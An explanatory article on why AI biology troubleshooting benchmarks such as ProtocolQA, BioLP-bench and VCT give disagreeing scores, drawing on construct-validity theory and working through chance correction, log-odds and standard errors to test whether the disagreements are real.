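# Why biology benchmarks for AI disagree, and how to check what they measure

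## What biology benchmarks claim to measure, and how their scores came to disagree

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models with one another or with people. Several biology benchmarks concern laboratory work, and their items start from a protocol, the written step-by-step instructions for a procedure. Usually the protocol contains an error, and the model has to troubleshoot, which means finding out why the procedure failed and how to fix it.

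The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a routine method for copying a stretch of DNA, is a simple example. A PCR machine heats the sample to about 95 °C to separate the two strands of DNA, cools it to about 58 °C so that primers (short starter pieces of DNA) can attach, and warms it to 72 °C while an enzyme builds the copies. Suppose an item writer changes the middle temperature to 80 °C and adds that the researcher found no copied DNA at the end. At 80 °C the primers do not stay attached, so the enzyme has nothing to extend. A good answer identifies that step and lowers the temperature.

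A score of 60% on a hundred such items means little on its own, so benchmark makers often have human specialists answer the same items. They then compare the model's score with the specialists' score, which is called the expert baseline.

### Why AI companies test troubleshooting

AI companies use these tests to estimate how much a model would help someone working in a laboratory, which takes much longer to measure directly. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model's release, OpenAI worries about a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. It hypothesizes that one of the main things such a person lacks is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing the work and seldom write down. The company has also drawn on studies in real laboratories, and it acknowledges that more of them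 might overturn its findings from question sets. But question sets are available sooner. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in 2024, it was still preparing its laboratory study and relied on question sets as an early indicator.

Four benchmarks matter most here. ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks from the organisation FutureHouse. Its questions are based on common published protocols with glaring errors added; the model is told the result and has to choose the fix. In BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, the model has to find the one mistake that would make an experiment fail, among harmless changes, and explain it in its own words. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a model from Meta, lists PCR and DNA sequencing among the 11 techniques BioLP-bench covers. The Virology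 Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions on practical virology, some with images. OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It uses protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online.

VCT and parts of LAB-Bench, including ProtocolQA, are among the most common tests in AI companies' biological risk assessments, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. People who write about these tests tend to treat them as closely related. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) groups BioLP-bench, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench as tests that plant a critical mistake in a protocol and check whether a model can find the step responsible. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* cites results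 on ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench as further support for what VCT suggests about models' practical skill, but such support is useful only if the tests agree when they should.

### The 2024 exchange

People suppose that ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench evaluate similar things, but Ivanov found that their results were inconsistent. Two models could score about the same on ProtocolQA while one of them got twice as many answers right on his own benchmark, BioLP-bench. He called this the "craziest thing" for him in a comment on a 2024 post by Luca Righetti, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. The post examined whether OpenAI's tests of o1-preview supported the company's claim that the model could not meaningfully help a novice with laboratory work. "It means that we might not measure things we think we measure," Ivanov wrote, adding that nobody knew the cause.

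Another participant asked whether the scores still looked inconsistent when compared with those of human experts. On ProtocolQA, the experts scored 79% and o1-preview scored 81%. On BioLP-bench, the experts scored 38% and o1-preview scored 36%. Both scored about half as high on BioLP-bench, so the participant suggested that it might just be "twice as hard". They would have found the results more inconsistent if o1-preview had matched the experts on only one of the tests.

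Ivanov replied that he had not had o1 in mind, and gave the scores of two older models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the first version of it) and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Put together, the figures from the thread look like this:

| Who took the test | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench | ProtocolQA score divided by BioLP-bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 48% | 7.1% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% | 3.1 |
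| o1-preview | 81% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Human experts | 79% | 38% | 2.1 |

"Twice as hard" fits the last two rows well but the first two badly. On Ivanov's reading, the older models lacked something that BioLP-bench requires and ProtocolQA does not, and Claude lacked more of it than GPT-4o did. That would explain how the two models could be 5 points apart on ProtocolQA while GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude on BioLP-bench.

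But a harder test of the same skill could also produce the first two rows, because weak test-takers can lose a larger share of their score than strong ones when items get harder. ProtocolQA is also multiple-choice, so some of Claude's 48% may have come from lucky guesses, which rarely work when the model has to write out the mistake itself. Four rows, two of them close to each other, are too few to tell which reading is right. The human row is also less reliable. Ivanov acknowledged that he had used graduate students for budget reasons, while LAB-Bench had used PhD-level scientists.

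Reading a whole protocol to find a mistake is a different task from reading what went wrong and choosing a repair from a list. If BioLP-bench is harder because of the searching, then saying it is harder and saying it measures something different are the same explanation. The two explanations are separate only if the difficulty comes from something else, such as planted errors that are less obvious. Saying that one test is harder therefore doesn't explain the disagreement until someone finds out what makes it harder and whether that is part of troubleshooting.

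### Three kinds of disagreement

Ivanov and the person who replied to him also meant different things by "inconsistent". Ivanov was comparing models with each other across two tests, while the person replying was comparing a model with people. It helps to distinguish disagreements about score level, the ranking of models, and how models compare with experts.

Two benchmarks disagree in level when the same test-taker gets a higher percentage on one than on the other, as in all four rows of the table. This alone doesn't show that the benchmarks measure different things, since a class can average 80% on one mathematics exam and 40% on the next when both test the same subject.

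Rankings disagree when one model beats another on the first benchmark and loses to it on the second. That doesn't happen among the models in the 2024 figures, where o1-preview comes first, GPT-4o second and Claude last on both tests. Ivanov had noticed a change in the size of the gaps, which is a weaker sign of trouble than a reversal.

Benchmarks do sometimes rank the same models in a different order. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than any other model the organisation had tested. On World Class Bio, SecureBio's set of 96 open questions on rare expert knowledge, the same version scored 53.2%. Three older OpenAI models scored higher once SecureBio corrected for questions they had refused to answer: GPT-5.2 Pro with 63.2%, GPT-5.4 with 57.2% and GPT-5.2 with 56.2%. The correction may account for part of this, since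 those models refused about 16% of the questions, which may not have been of average difficulty. More importantly, SecureBio does not present the two tests as measures of one skill. VCT tests practical virology and World Class Bio tests rare knowledge, so the different rankings are a problem only if both tests are given the same label.

Standing relative to experts is the kind the reply to Ivanov had in view. Strictly speaking, the 2024 table already contains a case, because o1-preview is 2 points above the experts on ProtocolQA and 2 points below them on BioLP-bench. Nobody should build on gaps that small. Two years later, however, the result that the reply would have counted as inconsistent turned up in OpenAI's own tests, and with wide gaps. OpenAI compares each model with a strong expert, one at about the 80th percentile of the specialists who took the test. The scores for GPT-6 Astra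 were as follows:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct | Expert at about the 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |
| VCT | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |

Astra beats the strong expert on two of the tests and trails on the other. The order is odd as well. For the experts, ProtocolQA is the easiest of the three and VCT the hardest. For Astra, on the plain scores, ProtocolQA is the hardest and VCT the easiest. If the tests differed only in how hard they were, people and model should find the same ones hard. And one might have guessed the opposite pattern, given that ProtocolQA uses well-known published procedures, which a model is likely to have read about, while TroubleshootingBench uses private ones. (This ProtocolQA is a rewritten version of 108 of the original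 questions, without answer options, so its scores do not compare with those from 2024.)

Differences between the experts could explain these results as easily as differences in the model's ability. A separate group of specialists set the expert score for each test. If the ProtocolQA group was unusually good, or worked under easier conditions, Astra's shortfall there would be weak evidence about Astra. Even so, one test simply being harder is a much less plausible explanation for these figures than it was for those of 2024.

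### What it takes for a score to measure a skill

Psychologists ran into this problem long ago with tests of personality and ability. They call the skill or trait a test is meant to measure its construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". One of its examples is the "ability to plan experiments", which a biology benchmark could also be built to measure. Nobody can observe such an attribute directly, so a test's makers have to argue that the score reflects it. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

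Their main illustration is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together.) Using the test to predict sweating needs no further justification. Concluding that it measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale would favour the anxiety interpretation, as would a lack of correlation with the students' career aims.

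Cronbach and Meehl applied the same reasoning to pairs of tests, writing that if two tests measure one construct, their scores should correlate. If the scores do not correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and the failed prediction alone is not enough to tell which. Ivanov's puzzle therefore has three possible explanations. ProtocolQA might reward something besides troubleshooting, such as skill at eliminating wrong options. BioLP-bench might penalise something besides poor troubleshooting, such as an answer that the automatic grader fails to recognise. Or "troubleshooting protocols" might be a loose name for several abilities that occur together in people with years of laboratory experience but not in language models. Ivanov's comment that people might not be measuring what they think they are is compatible with all three.

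Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, divided the flaws of tests into two groups. A test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct. A troubleshooting benchmark with only PCR items would have this defect, however good the items were. A test can also be too broad, so that scores depend partly on things unrelated to the construct. These can lower a score, as when a test of subject knowledge requires advanced reading skills, or raise it, as when the format gives clues or a test-taker already knows the passage. Such an influence is a method effect when it comes from how questions are asked or answers are graded. Most tests have both defects to some degree, and two benchmarks with different method effects can disagree even if they measure exactly the same skill.

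Researchers who build AI benchmarks have only partly adopted this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They broke each benchmark into the phenomenon of interest (their term for the construct), the task, the scoring metric and the claim drawn from the results. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, so the percentages do not apply directly to benchmarks like TroubleshootingBench. But they make it less surprising that two benchmarks with similar descriptions could circulate for a while before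 anyone compared their scores.

One response is to combine many benchmarks rather than rely on a single test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. If many imperfect benchmarks measure the same ability and err in different directions, averaging their scores should partly cancel the errors. But if ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench measure two different skills, their average is not a measure of either skill.

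Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick likewise placed validity in how people interpret and use a score. A VCT result can therefore be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, treats its VCT score as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge and explicitly not of the ability to carry a misuse project from start to finish. It also limits the result to the questions without images, which were 107 of the 279 in the version it used.

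The dispute over o1-preview was about an inference of this kind. OpenAI wanted to conclude that the model could not give a novice meaningful help in the laboratory. Righetti argued that a question set can support that conclusion only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. ProtocolQA plausibly met the first condition, since a model that failed at multiple-choice repairs to standard protocols would probably be a poor laboratory coach. But o1-preview scored 81%, so it did not fail. The score therefore did not support OpenAI's conclusion. It did not establish the opposite either, because a model can pass a test that is easier than the real task and still be of little use in the laboratory.

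## Calculating whether two sets of scores really disagree

The claim that BioLP-bench is "twice as hard" as ProtocolQA can be checked with arithmetic. If BioLP-bench is only a harder test of the same skill, every test-taker's score should drop by about the same amount between ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, whether the test-taker is a weak model, a strong model or a biologist. Whether the drops look the same depends on the scale used to measure them. In percentage points, the four test-takers of 2024 had similar drops: 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 36 for GPT-4o, 45 for o1-preview and 41 for the experts. As ratios, the drops varied widely, from a factor of 2.1 to a factor of 6.8. Neither percentage points nor ratios are the right scale for this comparison.

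### Removing the lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the ProtocolQA items and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its score will be p = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives the standard chance correction:

k = (p − g)/(1 − g)

The calculation below uses a g of 20%, the chance of guessing correctly among five options. Righetti used that figure when charting OpenAI's ProtocolQA results. It is an assumption, because not all the items have five options, and a later step changes it. With g at 20%, Claude's 48% becomes 0.28/0.80, or 35%. BioLP-bench has no answer options, so its scores need no correction.

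The formula treats partial knowledge as no knowledge. A model that can rule out two of five options will guess right a third of the time, and the correction removes only part of what it gains by guessing.

### Converting the scores to log-odds

The odds of a right answer are the share right divided by the share wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are zero at a score of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Claude's corrected score of 35% gives odds of 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, and log-odds of −0.62. Its score of 7.1% on BioLP-bench gives log-odds of −2.57, a drop of 1.95.

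This scale suits the question because, in a simple model of test-taking called the Rasch model, the log-odds of a right answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. If one test is harder than another by some amount, everyone's log-odds are lower by that amount on the harder test, regardless of ability.

| Who took the test | ProtocolQA | After chance correction | Log-odds | BioLP-bench | Log-odds | Drop |
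|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 48% | 35.0% | −0.62 | 7.1% | −2.57 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 41.3% | −0.35 | 17% | −1.59 | 1.23 |
| o1-preview | 81% | 76.3% | 1.17 | 36% | −0.58 | 1.74 |
| Human experts | 79% | 73.8% | 1.03 | 38% | −0.49 | 1.52 |

The drops in log-odds are much more alike than the ratios were, and they no longer follow the models' ability. The ratios made the two weaker models seem to lose the most on BioLP-bench, but in log-odds Claude's drop is close to o1-preview's, and GPT-4o's is noticeably smaller. The 0.72 difference between Claude's drop and GPT-4o's is all that remains of Ivanov's puzzle. If GPT-4o had lost as much as Claude, it would have scored about 9% on BioLP-bench instead of 17%.

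Saying that one score is twice another exaggerates the difference when both are near zero. Doubling the odds of a right answer raises a score from 7% to 13%, which almost doubles it, but from 48% only to 65% and from 90% only to 95%. The ratio also depends on whether right or wrong answers are counted. On BioLP-bench, GPT-4o got 2.4 times as many items right as Claude did, which is the same result as getting 11% fewer wrong.

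Scores near 100% cause the opposite problem, because they can hide real differences. On a test of 108 items, a model with 105 right and a model with 107 right are about 1.1 apart in log-odds, but that gap rests on two questions. One model could be far more skilled than the other, but the test has almost no items left that could show it, and converting the scores to log-odds doesn't fix this.

The Rasch model also assumes that both tests separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. Two tests of one skill could differ in this respect, with one of them stretching the gaps between models. That doesn't rescue the 2024 figures, at least taken at face value. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o is 3.7 times as wide on BioLP-bench as on ProtocolQA, whereas the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview is only two-thirds as wide. No single amount of stretching produces both. (The constant drop is also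 only approximate when a test mixes easy and hard items, as most do.)

Scores for two newer models add a little to the comparison. LLM Stats' leaderboard pages *ProtocolQA* and *BioLP-Bench* list xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking at 79% and 37%, a drop of 1.57, almost the same as the experts'. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives Meta's model 53.1% on ProtocolQA and 17.7% on BioLP-bench, a drop of 1.19, almost the same as GPT-4o's. Those two models are at the low end of the six, and Claude still has the largest drop.

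### How much of the gap could be noise

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much the score typically varies from draw to draw. When each answer is either right or wrong and the items are independent, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the fraction of items answered correctly and n is the number of items.

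ProtocolQA is small, so scores on it have wide confidence intervals. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) ran a commercial model on 108 of its items. The model scored 53.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 63%. Claude's 48% and GPT-4o's 53% both fall within that interval.

For Claude, the formula gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Correcting for chance means dividing this by 0.8, which gives 6.0 points, because removing the guesses stretches the scale and the noise with it. Converting to log-odds means dividing again, by k(1 − k), which gives 0.26. The same steps give 0.25 for GPT-4o. The standard error of the gap between the two models is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two numbers, or 0.36. The 0.72 discrepancy is therefore about two standard errors, right at the conventional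 threshold of 1.96, and this calculation doesn't yet include the noise in the BioLP-bench scores.

BioLP-bench is several times larger. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives four models' scores on it with error margins, such as 15.9% plus or minus 2.6 points and 25.0% plus or minus 3.1, which suggest between 750 and 800 independent answers. The number of different items could be lower, because Meta repeated its shorter question sets to collect at least 625 answers. If BioLP-bench has 770 items, it adds a standard error of 0.17 to the gap between Claude and GPT-4o. This raises the total standard error to 0.40 and reduces the discrepancy to 1.8 standard errors. The discrepancy's 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 1.50, which includes both zero and a difference twice as large as the one observed.

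These figures allow only for the choice of items. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, points out that a model's answers also vary from run to run, sometimes by more than the gap reported between two different models. Set-ups vary as well. Ivanov's figure for GPT-4o on ProtocolQA was 53%, while Righetti took 57% from OpenAI's report, a difference of about four questions on a test of 108 items. With 57%, GPT-4o's drop becomes 1.44 and the discrepancy shrinks from 0.72 to 0.52.

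### Items that share a protocol

BioLP-bench's 770 items cover 11 techniques, or about 70 items per technique, and many of these are likely to be variants of the same protocol. The items are therefore probably not separate pieces of evidence, although the calculation so far treats them that way.

Suppose a benchmark maker writes ten items from one PCR protocol, each with a different planted error. A model may fail several of them because it misunderstands how primers attach, or pass most of them because it has seen the original protocol. So a researcher learns less from these ten items than from ten items based on different protocols, though still more than from a single item.

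Statisticians call these groups clusters, and a clustered standard error accounts for how similar the answers within each cluster are. Miller describes it as a sliding scale, from counting the whole cluster as one observation when its answers always agree to using the ordinary formula when they are unrelated. On three well-known benchmarks, the clustered error was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary one. The largest ratio came from a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

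*BenchBench-Protocol* has 149 tasks from 96 source protocols and calculates its confidence intervals by redrawing whole protocols instead of single tasks. Meta redrew single questions, so the margins for BioLP-bench in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* are probably too narrow. If clustering doubled BioLP-bench's standard error, the total standard error for the 2024 comparison would rise to 0.50, and the discrepancy would be 1.45 standard errors. Errors of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

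### Comparing answers item by item

The figure of 0.40 may also be too large, because it treats the two scores as independent when Claude and GPT-4o presumably answered the same questions. A harder set of questions lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences.

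The gain depends on how often the models succeed and fail on the same items. If their answers had a correlation of 0.5 on both benchmarks, the standard error of the 2024 discrepancy would fall from 0.40 to 0.28, and the discrepancy of 0.72 would be 2.5 standard errors. A correlation of 0.16 would be enough to bring it to the conventional threshold. If the correlation were 0.5 but the standard error on BioLP-bench were doubled to account for clustering, the discrepancy would be 2.0 standard errors.

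Whether the scores in Ivanov's example really disagree depends on the size of the standard error, which anyone with the item-by-item answers could calculate in an afternoon. From the percentages in the thread alone, we can only say that the disagreement is between roughly 1.4 and 2.5 standard errors.

Ivanov's pair also needs a stricter threshold because he chose it as a striking example. Four test-takers form six pairs, and Claude and GPT-4o have the most different drops. The largest of several differences will often look large by chance. A common correction for six comparisons raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.6, which the discrepancy does not reach even with the favourable correlation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models. Mandujano Reyes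 scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims that one model beats another need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

Another safeguard is to see how far a model disagrees with itself. The method that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts includes a comparison of two samples from one model, where the true difference is known to be zero. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) happens to contain something similar. It gives two sets of scores for Grok 4, one for the version that developers reach through a programming interface and one for the consumer web version:

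| Version of Grok 4 | BioLP-bench | VCT, text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | 47% | 60% |
| Web | 44% | 71% |

The two versions of Grok 4 rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The gap between the tests is 0.53 log-odds for one version and 1.14 for the other, a difference of 0.61. That is nearly as large as the difference between Claude and GPT-4o, even though both versions use the same underlying model. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions may run with different instructions or tools, but a different kind of biological skill on the web is an implausible explanation.

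### Changing the guessing rate

The 20% guessing rate still needs checking. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares found between four and seven options per ProtocolQA item. They corrected for chance using each item's number of options, which lowered the 53.7% to 39.7%. That implies an average guessing rate of about 23%. If every item had four options, the rate would be 25%. The next table repeats the comparison at each rate, without pairing or clustering, and adds a row with no correction for chance.

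| Guessing rate g | Claude's drop | GPT-4o's drop | Discrepancy | Standard error | Discrepancy in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 2.49 | 1.71 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 1.95 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| 23% | 1.83 | 1.13 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 1.76 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.6 |

The discrepancy looks statistically significant only without the correction for guessing. Most of the change comes from the standard error, because when a quarter of the answers could be lucky, a score of 48% is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Raising the guessing rate from 20% to 25% weakens the case for a discrepancy further. At 25%, o1-preview's drop becomes 1.66 and the experts' 1.43, so the order of the four stays the same.

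The number of items is also uncertain. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes ProtocolQA as having 82 questions, not 108. With 82 items and a 20% guessing rate, the discrepancy would be 1.6 standard errors.

### When a disagreement needs explaining

A workable rule is to correct multiple-choice scores for guessing, convert the scores on both tests to log-odds, and find each test-taker's drop from one test to the other. Two drops disagree enough to need an explanation when they differ by more than about two standard errors, calculated from item-by-item differences and clustered by protocol. The difference should exceed that threshold at every plausible guessing rate. Two standard errors is too lenient if someone picked the pair out of several because it looked odd.

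Ivanov's example does not meet this standard. This does not show that the benchmarks agree, because the 2024 data could easily have missed a real difference. If the true discrepancy were exactly 0.72, an unpaired comparison with these tests would detect it less than half the time.

OpenAI's 2026 results, by contrast, contain a discrepancy that the choice of items is very unlikely to have produced. In log-odds, with no correction for guessing, GPT-6 Astra is 0.51 below the strong expert on the open-ended ProtocolQA (108 items) and 1.03 above on VCT (322 items). The discrepancy of 1.54 is nearly five standard errors, even if the expert scores are as noisy as the model's. A difference between the two groups of experts could still have produced it.

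Miller gives a formula for the number of items a comparison needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. Adapted to drops in log-odds, the formula is n = 7.85 × V/δ², where δ is the discrepancy to be detected and V is the variance the comparison would have with a single item on each test. For two models that score like Claude and GPT-4o, V is about 36 without pairing and 19 with a correlation of 0.5.

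| True discrepancy in log-odds | Items needed on each test, unpaired | Items needed on each test, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 290 | 150 |
| 0.72 | 550 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 1,140 | 600 |
| 0.36 | 2,200 | 1,150 |

Detecting a discrepancy half as large takes four times as many items. The table assumes independent items, so a benchmark with clustered items needs more than the table shows, and four times as many if clustering doubles the standard error. When items are clustered by protocol, adding new protocols helps more than planting new errors in old ones.

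When researchers can't add questions to a test, they can ask each existing question several times and average the results. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Further repeats help little, because they reduce only the randomness in the answers and leave the uncertainty that comes from which questions are on the test.

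## Comparing what the questions ask for

Arithmetic can show that two tests disagree without explaining why. The easiest next step is to compare a few questions from each test, which takes a few hours and no model runs. The labels in company reports are a poor substitute for reading the questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench under experimental design and VCT under knowledge, whereas Epoch AI describes VCT as a test of troubleshooting.

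Five things are worth recording for each test: where the protocol came from, who introduced the error, whether the model is told how the experiment failed, what the model must name to earn the point, and how much knowledge is enough to earn it.

### How each test is built

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes how hired experts wrote the questions for ProtocolQA2, the successor to ProtocolQA. The experts start from a protocol on a public site or in a journal, or submit one of their own, which may be unpublished. They change something, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. Then they write a question that describes a hypothetical result, and the model has to identify the error that would cause it. The 125 new questions have no answer options and use longer, more complex protocols than ProtocolQA does. In some, the model has to find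 the error in a document such as a PDF.

Each ProtocolQA2 question ends with an instruction to return only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. This makes grading easier but changes the task, because a good colleague who hears that a PCR failed will usually suggest two or three things to check.

In BioLP-bench the model has less to go on, because the question doesn't describe what the failure looks like.

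TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three for each of 52 private protocols. Scientists with PhDs supplied the protocols and wrote the questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the planted errors as subtle or realistic mistakes of execution, such as poor technique when breaking up a sample. Such a mistake can happen even when the written protocol is correct, so comparing the text with a standard version may not reveal it.

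VCT aims for questions whose answers are not available online, and many of its questions require tacit knowledge. BioProBench, another protocol benchmark, is the most varied of these tests. Its tasks include recognising and correcting errors, putting steps in order and writing protocols.

The table compares these tests with BenchBench-Protocol, which works differently and is discussed separately below. The last column is a judgement of the least knowledge needed to earn a point.

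| Test | Source of the protocol | Who introduced the error | What the model learns about the failure | What the model has to name | Knowledge that could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Common published protocols | Question writers | The result | The fix, from a list | Textbook knowledge of common methods |
| BioLP-bench | Protocols for 11 techniques | The test's author | Only that one mistake causes failure | The mistake, with an explanation | Textbook knowledge and a sense of which changes are harmless |
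| ProtocolQA2 | Public protocols and some unpublished ones | Hired experts | The result | One error | Textbook knowledge, applied to a long protocol |
| TroubleshootingBench | Scientists' own unpublished protocols | The same scientists | The result | The error and its correction | Hands-on experience |
| VCT | Practical virology | Question writers | A problem in words, often with an image | The answer to a specific question | Hands-on experience in virology |
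| BioProBench, error tasks | Public protocols | The benchmark's makers | No result | Whether a step is wrong, or the corrected step | Typical values for common steps |
| BioProBench, ordering tasks | Public protocols | Nobody | No result | The right order of steps | Familiarity with how procedures usually run |
| BenchBench-Protocol | Published protocols that scientists later adapted | Usually nobody | Depends on the task | The right change and its consequences | Experience of what tends to work |

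Any of the differences between the ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench rows could have produced the pattern that puzzled Ivanov, and his figures cannot separate them.

OpenAI's 2026 results are harder to explain this way. The open-ended ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both ask the model to read about a failure and explain the error in its own words. TroubleshootingBench's errors are subtler, which should, if anything, make it harder, yet GPT-6 Astra scored higher on it. The wording of the questions doesn't obviously explain this, so the expert groups, answer keys and grading are better places to look.

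### One PCR protocol in eight versions

Writing out the PCR example in full makes the differences easier to see:

1. Mix the DNA with two primers, the four building blocks of DNA, a heat-resistant enzyme and a buffer.
2. Heat the mixture to 95 °C for 2 minutes.
3. Repeat this cycle 30 times: 95 °C for 30 seconds, 58 °C for 30 seconds, 72 °C for 1 minute.
4. Hold the mixture at 72 °C for 5 minutes, then cool it to 4 °C.
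5. Run the product on a gel, where the copied DNA should form a single band.

The 58 °C step is called annealing. These primers start to come off the DNA in large numbers at about 63 °C, so 58 °C is a sensible choice. The planted error is again 80 °C. The questions below are made up in the style of each test.

| Test | The PCR question | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | The gel shows no band. Which change would fix this: anneal at 58 °C, double the time at 72 °C, use half as much primer, or run fewer cycles? | Knowing what annealing does; comparing four suggestions |
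| BioLP-bench | The protocol also has 32 cycles instead of 30 and cools to 10 °C instead of 4 °C. Which mistake will make the experiment fail? | Checking every step; predicting the effect of each change; dismissing the harmless ones |
| ProtocolQA2 | PCR is one stage of a protocol several pages long. The gel shows no band. Name the one error responsible. | Working back from the result to the right stage; committing to one cause |
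| TroubleshootingBench | In a laboratory's private protocol, a student sets annealing to 66 °C after switching primers. The band is very faint. What went wrong? | Knowing how primers behave near their limit; distinguishing a weak reaction from a failed one |
| VCT | A photograph shows the gel. What is the most likely cause of its appearance? | Reading a gel; knowing which causes are common in practice |
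| BioProBench, error task | Is "anneal at 80 °C for 30 seconds" correct? If not, correct it. | Knowing the usual range |
| BioProBench, ordering task | Put the five shuffled steps in order. | Knowing how a PCR runs from start to finish |
| BenchBench-Protocol | "I'm using this protocol with new primers that come off at 56 °C. What should I change, and what should I watch for?" | Choosing a new temperature; planning a trial run; foreseeing unwanted bands |

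A model can answer the ordering question correctly without detecting the 80 °C error, because the error doesn't change the order of the steps. A high score on ordering tasks is therefore weak evidence of troubleshooting skill, even though both tasks use the same protocol.

Some stated results narrow down the cause more than others. An empty gel fits many causes, including missing enzyme, damaged DNA and a wrong temperature. Several unwanted bands would point more directly to an annealing temperature that is too low, which lets primers attach in the wrong places. If the writer had changed 58 °C to 45 °C, stating the extra bands would have given the model a strong hint. In the BioLP-bench version, the model would have had to predict the extra bands and then decide whether they count as failure.

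A model that has read thousands of PCR protocols could also flag the 80 °C as unusual without knowing anything about primers. In most PCR protocols with three temperatures, the annealing temperature is the lowest, but here it is higher than the 72 °C that follows. This shortcut helps in every version where the unusual temperature is visible, though it helps less in the TroubleshootingBench version, because 66 °C is a normal annealing temperature for some primers. It does not help in the BenchBench-Protocol version, where the published protocol contains no error.

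Changing one thing at a time would show which difference matters. For example, someone could add a sentence describing the failed result to each BioLP-bench question, then run the same models on both versions. If two models are far apart on the original questions but close together once they know the result, the weaker model can presumably reason backward from a failure but has trouble searching a protocol and predicting what each change would do. If the gap stays the same, the missing sentence was not the cause. This comparison would also be much less noisy than one between two separate benchmarks, because both versions contain the same protocols and errors.

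### Tasks from changes that scientists made

Most of these tests use problems that a writer thought of, but BenchBench-Protocol, released in August 2026, bases its questions on work that scientists did. It comes from Benchling, which runs a platform where biologists plan and record laboratory work. Benchling's team compared published protocols with the versions that contributing scientists had adapted on the platform for new experiments. From each difference, the team developed a question, phrased as a scientist would put it to a chatbot, and a weighted list of points that a good answer should cover.

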